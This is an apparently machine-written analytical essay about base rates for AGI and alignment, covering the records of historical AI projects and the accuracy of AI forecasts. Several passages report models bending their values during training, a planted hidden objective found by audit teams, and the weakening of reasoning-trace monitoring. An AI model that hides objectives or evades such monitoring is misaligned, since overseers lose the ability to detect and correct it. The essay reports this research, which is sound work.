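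By August, AI had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)".

These famous cases can't establish a new rate, because they leave out AI's failures. A fairer count needs a list of problems fixed in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem to settle them with computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

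At 1/170 a year, all the world's mathematicians together would settle about two of 68 conjectures every five years. One model settled two (3%) in a single evaluation that cost at most $20,400. The comparison is rough because Bloom picked problems for their interest and difficulty, AI Impacts used a different set, and two successes are a very small sample. But earlier AI systems had already solved some of the Erdős problems, so the ones left in August were probably harder than average.

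The 1/170 rate may have been a good summary of how fast people solved conjectures, but it stopped applying when the effort changed. Counting effort instead of years would have caught part of the change. If ten times as much equally good work goes into each problem, the annual chance rises from 0.6% to about 6%. But a thousand attempts by a model that can't do research mathematics don't raise the chance. Work by a capable model is a new kind of attempt, and no record of human attempts could have shown when such a model would arrive.

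The same thing could happen to the rate for AGI, but we can't tell from the mathematics how large the change would be. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works, but much of the work AGI would have to do can't be checked this way. Kucharski argues that solving mathematics won't solve intelligence. Brown made a related point in August, when he said that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

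### Using the model when there is direct evidence

Davidson meant his model for cases where good direct evidence is lacking. He notes that nobody needs a prior for the next iPhone's release date if Apple has announced it, and that extending the trend works better where progress is measurable and steady.

The model therefore can't be used to forecast OpenAI's automated researcher. At 1/370 a year, the chance of AGI between now and the end of March 2028 is under 0.4%. That figure doesn't account for an automated researcher being a narrower goal than AGI, or for OpenAI's published measurements of how well its agents do research tasks.

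The model is still useful for showing what an AGI forecast depends on. With a generous *f* of 1/50 and a clock that starts in 2020, so that only six failures count, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is only 10 / (6 + 49 + 10), or 15%. Anyone who gives AGI even odds by 2036 is therefore relying on evidence about current AI systems and has to defend that evidence, because precedents like the Moon landing and the atomic bomb aren't enough to justify those odds.

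The model suits alignment better, because nobody can measure how much of the problem of aligning much smarter systems remains. If serious work on it began in 2015, eight years had passed without success when OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023. With *f* at 1/100, the chance that the field would solve the problem within the programme's four years was 4 / (8 + 99 + 4), or 3.6%. With *f* at 1/20, which implies even odds of success within 19 years of starting, the chance was 13%. If the field was growing so fast that each year counted as 2.5 trials, the chances were 8% and 20%. The eight years without success hardly affect the result at the lower value of *f*, and there is no record of similar problems that would show which value is right.

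## What became of earlier AI and alignment projects

Organised attempts to build intelligent machines go back seventy years. Their sponsors stated a goal in advance, and most also set a deadline or a budget. These attempts are the closest match to OpenAI's automated researcher project. Superalignment has only a few comparable programmes, and most are too recent to judge.

### Machine intelligence by a deadline

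In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten men to spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500.

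Several people came for only part of the summer. According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial program demonstrated was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. It was a real advance, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived with it already working, so it was not a result of the summer's work. The organisers thought the main obstacle was poor programming, not a lack of machine capacity. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes progress in AI mainly to growing computing power.

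DARPA, then called ARPA, set a much more precise goal in 1971. It gave researchers five years and about $15 million to build a system that understood continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate under 10%. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had an error rate of about 5% with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It accepted only a narrow range of sentences, which the target allowed. ARPA then declined to fund the follow-up the researchers had hoped for.

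Japan's Fifth Generation project was far more ambitious. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge and work out what their users wanted. The designers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and the computer answers questions by proving conclusions from them. They planned special machines that could perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

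The Fifth Generation machines reached about 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. But hardly anyone wanted them, because cheaper general-purpose computers were improving quickly. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a *New York Times* report from June 1992, when the government was offering to give the software away, even to foreigners. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said critics were attacking it for having "failed to achieve such grand goals". The project would count as a success in a forecast about inference speed but as a failure in one about intelligent computers.

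Even the project's cost in dollars depends on the exchange rate used. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, which implies 130 yen to the dollar. At roughly 250 yen to the dollar, the rate when the project began, the cost was about $217 million. The newspaper credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, while Ishikawa counts about 100 young engineers employed on it.

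### Strategic Computing

Partly in response to Japan, DARPA started the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 to produce, within ten years, machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the spending at $1,000,417,776 and conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised.

The official who conceived the programme thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed schedule and wanted to follow whatever looked promising. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress and the military, so he insisted on three products with timelines: a driverless land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. Roland and Shiman suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance". Flyvbjerg found the same kind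 of strategic misrepresentation in railway budgets.

The results were mixed:

- The navy got two planning systems that it used extensively.
- DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant and the land vehicle, though the assistant yielded some useful components.
- Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 targets.
- Computer vision and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were the biggest disappointments, although they had looked the most promising.
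- A system for planning military transport reportedly repaid all the programme's spending on AI during the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without endorsing it.

Three of the programme's leaders left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. By the end of the decade, DARPA had redirected the effort toward fast computers for scientific calculation, which they describe as the old programme without the AI. The programme ended on 30 June 1993, largely unnoticed.

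*Computer technology*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that "it would be misleading to label the undertaking a failure", because the programme had many aims and military technology takes 15 or 20 years to reach the field. That is a reasonable judgment of the programme's value, but a 1983 forecast that DARPA would have thinking machines by 1993 was still wrong.

The history of the programme barely survived, because DARPA commissioned it and then withdrew the money. The official responsible thought that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The historians learned the total cost only through a freedom-of-information request. Less famous failures may have left no usable record.

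### Cyc and the simulated brains

Some projects fell short even though they kept their leader, goal and funding. The best example is Cyc, which the AI researcher Doug Lenat began in 1984. He wanted to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out, such as that a dropped apple falls. He expected that once the computer had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc, his project to build a comprehensive store of knowledge, would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years, close to his higher figure, but had written about 24 million rules, nearly 100 times his minimum. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as ready for use after 31 years, and it found paying customers. Liu's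 *Cyc*, a critical obituary, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence, partly because Lenat's company kept so much secret. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc persists.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate the brain in detail. In 2009 he said that building a human brain in a computer was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat, compared with the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. The project closed at the end of 2024.

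In 2013 the European Union made the Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to found, one of its flagship research programmes, planned to run for ten years with €1.19 billion. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed a letter criticizing its narrow focus and its management, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership. It shifted toward brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, having spent about €607 million, though researchers still use the atlases.

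### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, reached two famous goals. Its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind then turned to predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. In 2020, its program AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at a contest where teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions that score about 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

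AlphaGo and AlphaFold, like the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, had checkable results and measurable progress. AlphaGo could also play millions of games against itself, and AlphaFold could learn from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had published. An automated AI researcher has some of the same advantages, since a computer can score many machine-learning experiments. Researchers trying to align much smarter systems have no reliable score and no past examples to learn from.

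DeepMind also set no public deadline at the start of either project. It announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional about three months after the match. Working this way lets a laboratory keep its failures private, which isn't possible for a company that announces a date years ahead, as OpenAI did for March 2028.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, run many copies of it, and use those copies to align still more capable systems. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

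OpenAI also said what would count as success, which few of the older projects did. The team would have to convince the machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. This standard is vaguer than a test with a pass mark, but it at least let people outside the company judge the result.

OpenAI pledged its alignment initiative 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, to be used over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling this "the largest investment in alignment ever made". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work and said that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that leaders routinely refused its requests for more.

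The pledge was also hard to interpret. One source told Kahn that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. Even 20% each year would have been a shrinking share as OpenAI's computing power grew, because the percentage was of the 2023 total. If computing power doubled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would be 2.5%, or about 0.6% if the pledge meant 5% a year. According to Kahn's sources, the team's allocation fell short on any reading.

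The team still did some research. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, used a small model, GPT-2, to stand in for human supervisors. GPT-2 labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that ordinary human supervision could still "scale poorly to superhuman models without further work". OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

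In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever played no part in directing the team after that. Most of them said that computing power became harder to get, though one said it had been a problem from the start. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week after what he called a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The programme, planned for four years, had lasted ten and a half months.

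OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge. After Leike's resignation, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they favoured rigorous testing and a close feedback loop. That can be a sensible way to do safety research, but no other team took on the 2023 goal with its deadline, so the programme counts as abandoned. OpenAI formed its next team with alignment in its name, the mission alignment team, in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026 (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

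Superalignment's result is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because the team got less than a quarter of its planned time and, by Kahn's account, far less computing power than promised. It is much better evidence about how long a company will support such a programme when the programme competes with products for chips.

The problem was still unsolved in September 2026, ten months before the original deadline. OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself and stays aligned. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the limits of two training methods. Developers can reward good behaviour, but the model may still behave badly in situations that the training didn't cover. They can also start from data that encourages good behaviour, but hard training afterwards can teach the model to bend its values to reach a goal. Pachocki also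 said that OpenAI's main safeguard, reading the model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

He reported progress and described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the model before it. His plan is also close to the 2023 one. He wants to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment. But he doubted that anyone would soon have a satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Superalignment had made that one of its main research topics.

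### Other alignment programmes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the oldest organisation in the field. Its early research aimed at a mathematical theory of how a reliable artificial agent should reason, and led to a well-regarded 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. In 2017 it began new lines of research, most of which it kept private. In December 2020 MIRI said that this newer work had largely failed, in that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. Since 2024 MIRI has put policy and public communication first, because it thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time.

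MIRI is unusual in announcing its own failure. DARPA let Strategic Computing end quietly.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. Its researchers are trying to build a "gatekeeper", a system that checks another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and quantifies the risk. The agency planned several years of work, so a forecaster should not count the programme as a success or a failure until it ends.

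In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Earlier that year, Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Finding one planted problem falls far short of reliably detecting most problems. The deadline is either four weeks or about thirteen months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, and nobody has published a list of problems that could be used to judge whether "most" are detected.

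### Two success rates

The table scores the eleven projects that have ended or that have run long enough to judge. A project succeeds on the strict standard if it reached its original goal, by its deadline if it had one, and outsiders could confirm that it had. It succeeds on the lenient standard if its members delivered at least one substantial thing they had promised, even if late or smaller than planned.

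| Project | Goal and deadline | Money | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | A significant advance in AI, summer 1956 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| ARPA speech understanding | 1,000 words with under 10% errors, 1976 | About $15 million | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason and understand their users, 1992 | ¥54 billion | No | Yes |
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence, 1993 | $1.0 billion | No | Yes |
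| Cyc | Common sense, then learning by reading; no firm deadline | $200 million | No | No |
| Blue Brain | A simulated human brain, 2019 | No full total | No | Yes |
| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain, 2023 | €607 million | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo | Beat a top Go player; no deadline | Not published | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Predict protein shapes accurately; no deadline | Not published | Yes | Yes |
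| MIRI's research from 2017 | New foundations for alignment; no deadline | A few million dollars a year | No | No |
| Superalignment | Solve the core problems of alignment, July 2027 | Not published | No | No |

The strict rate is 3 out of 11, or 27%, and the lenient rate is 8 out of 11, or 73%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 61% for the strict rate and from 39% to 94% for the lenient one. These ranges are too narrow because they assume that the projects are independent and a random sample, but Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project shared a founder and an approach, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold are on the list because they worked.

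Other choices are just as defensible. Adding IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles, which five teams completed in 2005, would raise the strict rate to 5 out of 13, or 38%. Under the lenient standard, counting Cyc as a success because it had customers would give 9 out of 11, while giving the Dartmouth workshop no credit for the Logic Theorist would give 7.

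The strict success rate falls if we count only the seven projects whose deadlines were set about a year or more ahead. One of the seven succeeded, a rate of 14%, with an interval from under 1% to 58%. That was ARPA's speech programme, which also had the most precise target. OpenAI's research intern would count as a second success only under the lenient standard, because outsiders can't check the measurements.

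For the automated researcher, the closest success rate is 14%, but it is probably too low. Most of the failed projects relied on methods that their designers hoped would work once they had built enough, whereas OpenAI already has a method that improves with more computing power. Both alignment programmes failed, but two failures are very weak evidence about the success rate, since even if such programmes succeeded 78% of the time, two in a row would fail about one time in twenty.

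### Why the failures failed

A wrong technical approach was the most common problem. The Fifth Generation relied on logic programming and special hardware, Cyc relied on handwritten rules, and the brain simulations began before anyone knew enough about how real brains are wired. Strategic Computing needed all of its parts to work, and only some did. Roland and Shiman contrast this with Apollo, where the components already existed or were within reach and the main task was to connect them.

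Sponsors also withdrew resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get the computing power it was promised, the Human Brain Project spent about half of its planned budget, and Strategic Computing lost money to budget cuts. This cause often follows from the first, because sponsors lose interest when results disappoint. DARPA cut its AI work partly because one office director thought the field was going nowhere. Superalignment, however, ran short of computing power before anyone could have known whether its approach would work.

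Strategic Computing lost three leaders in 1985, the Human Brain Project replaced its leadership in 2015, and both heads of Superalignment left in the same week. A leader may matter most as an advocate. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the Superalignment team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

Strategic Computing, the Human Brain Project and MIRI all changed their goals. This was usually a sensible response to bad news, so it is better to treat a changed goal as a sign that a project is in trouble than as a separate cause of failure.

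Neither stable leadership nor patient funding was enough on its own for a project to succeed. Lenat led Cyc until his death in 2023, and the project always had funding.

### What construction records would have missed

Several of these failures look like well-run projects when judged by cost and schedule. The Human Brain Project ended after ten years, as planned, and cost €607 million, 49% less than its original budget of €1,190 million. The Dartmouth workshop took one summer. Cyc took close to the amount of labour in Lenat's higher estimate. When a sponsor fixes a research project's budget and end date, any shortfall is in the results, whereas a builder with a fixed design usually has to find more money or time.

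An uplift would not have helped forecast Superalignment's outcome. Adding 50% to its four-year schedule gives a finish date of July 2029, more than five years after OpenAI closed the team.

Research projects are also easier to abandon than construction projects. A half-built power station has contracts and debts attached and is worth little until someone finishes it. OpenAI could close its Superalignment team by reassigning about 25 people and using the chips for something else.

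Construction records also contain little evidence about how often a rival method makes a whole project pointless, because roads rarely become obsolete before they open. In AI, by contrast, ordinary computers overtook Japan's inference machines while engineers were still building them.

Overrun data doesn't capture the success of a project that does far better than anyone planned, such as AlphaFold, which took about four years to solve a fifty-year-old problem. It also leaves out benefits that appear outside the original project. DARPA cancelled its autonomous land vehicle, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon kept working on driverless cars, and two of the university's vehicles finished the 2005 desert race.

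## How accurate AI predictions have been

Strategic Computing's ten-year schedule and Superalignment's four-year schedule were also forecasts, and both were too short. People have been forecasting AI progress as a whole since the 1950s, so there are many more forecasts to check than projects. The famous forecasts of the 1960s overestimated how fast AI would progress, while most of those made between 2016 and 2025 underestimated it.

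### Simon, Minsky and the 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved that date back 16 years, to about 1994.

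Sceptics often cite such quotations as proof that AI experts are always wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for Open Philanthropy and found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. In the passage predicting that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, Simon added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. The most extravagant quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, has Minsky promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

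A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field thought. About 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. The first two groups' dates had passed by 2022, so about six in ten respondents were too optimistic, though the rest may still be right.

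Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for narrow commercial uses, and the collection of forecasts he used contains only three from between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI. This weakens the claim that experts have been promising AGI in vain for seventy years. The early failed forecasts are closer to one mistake shared by a small group than to dozens of independent mistakes.

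### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The joke that AI is always about 20 years away had some truth in it. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the lean years for AI funding in the 1980s and 1990s, showed much the same pattern. The data didn't support the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

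The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and both Armstrong and Sotala agree. They read one column as marking whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a trend. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

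Armstrong later regrouped the data by the kind of person making the prediction:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Of the groups, people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for predicting that AGI was 10 to 25 years away in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

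The collection also drew heavily on three sources. In an edited version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who compiled the original collection worked with MIRI, whose co-founder belonged to the futurist circle, so they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

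Armstrong and Sotala's better argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts develop good judgment when they find out quickly whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AGI gets that feedback. They also separated predictions about "grind", meaning steady work whose pace people can estimate, from predictions about insight, such as when someone will prove a famous conjecture. They thought people were fairly good at predicting grind and had little hope of predicting insight.

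### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of collecting only published predictions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median predicted date was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

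| Survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom | AI experts | 2040 to 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | 2056 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 |

These dates depend heavily on the question's wording. In 2016, researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years away, while those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%. In 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two events are almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

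The newest large survey defines AGI more carefully. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

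Experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 only on a condition that they thought had an 80% chance of being met, so their overall chance by 2050 was about 40%. Their median date for the conditional chance to reach 75% was 2065, which puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

Other people's predictions changed much faster. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the AI programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had just finished a video explaining why experts' timelines were getting longer. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026),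 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected similar changes of mind from that month, but also found a good number of people who hadn't changed theirs.

More recent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. If AGI arrived in 2047, the 2023 survey would have been exactly right, and the people who panicked in 2026 would have overreacted. These surveys can't yet be scored on AGI, but they also asked about smaller events, some of which have happened.

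### The milestones of the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing good Python code. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers' answers implied about nine would be reached by then, and judged that ten had been, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* similarly concluded that the researchers had got it "just right".

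Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. The score got worse when Levermore adjusted their forecasts to expect everything 1.5 times later or sooner, so the overall pace of progress they predicted was about right.

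That score is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met and gave each the same probability, 28%, would have scored 0.22. The researchers knew roughly how many milestones would be met but little about which ones. The weak result is partly due to Levermore's method, because he rounded many of their probabilities down.

The average also combined errors in opposite directions. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. The verdict can therefore be consistent with the conclusion of a post co-written by journalist Kelsey Piper that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised both researchers and superforecasters.

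### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had put on four AI results that then occurred:

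| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but still thought these results unlikely. But the four surprises aren't independent, because the same few families of models produced all of them. A forecaster who misjudged language models once would have been wrong on every row.

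The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

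Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked terribly for AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

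An earlier tournament produced a similar split. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting website Metaculus to run 111 questions on AI, with horizons from six months to over six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had been answered, and that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and economic indicators.

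### One year ahead

People forecast benchmark results much better when they only had to look a year ahead. A benchmark here is a fixed set of tasks, mostly scored by the percentage solved. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, answered its survey asking for forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
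|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
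| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two rows show a second starting score because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open. The survey ran from 30 November to 20 January, according to AI Digest's *how 2025 ai forecasts fared so far* (2025). Anyone who forecast the FrontierMath score after the announcement had already seen more than half of the year's gain. The RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right, even though o3 changed little on that benchmark.

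The largest error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low. Part of the error came from the survey, which quoted an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. But even from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most about $19 billion. It grew 4.8 times. Epoch AI points out that the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

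People who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate predictions over the year.

### Where forecasts missed by decades

Forecasts about mathematical research were the least accurate. In 2016 the median researcher gave even odds that AI would be proving and generating top theorems by 2066. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the predicted date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI system seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

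Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

This fits Armstrong and Sotala's warning that nobody can forecast insight. They expected such forecasts to have wide errors in both directions, and these happened to predict dates that were too late.

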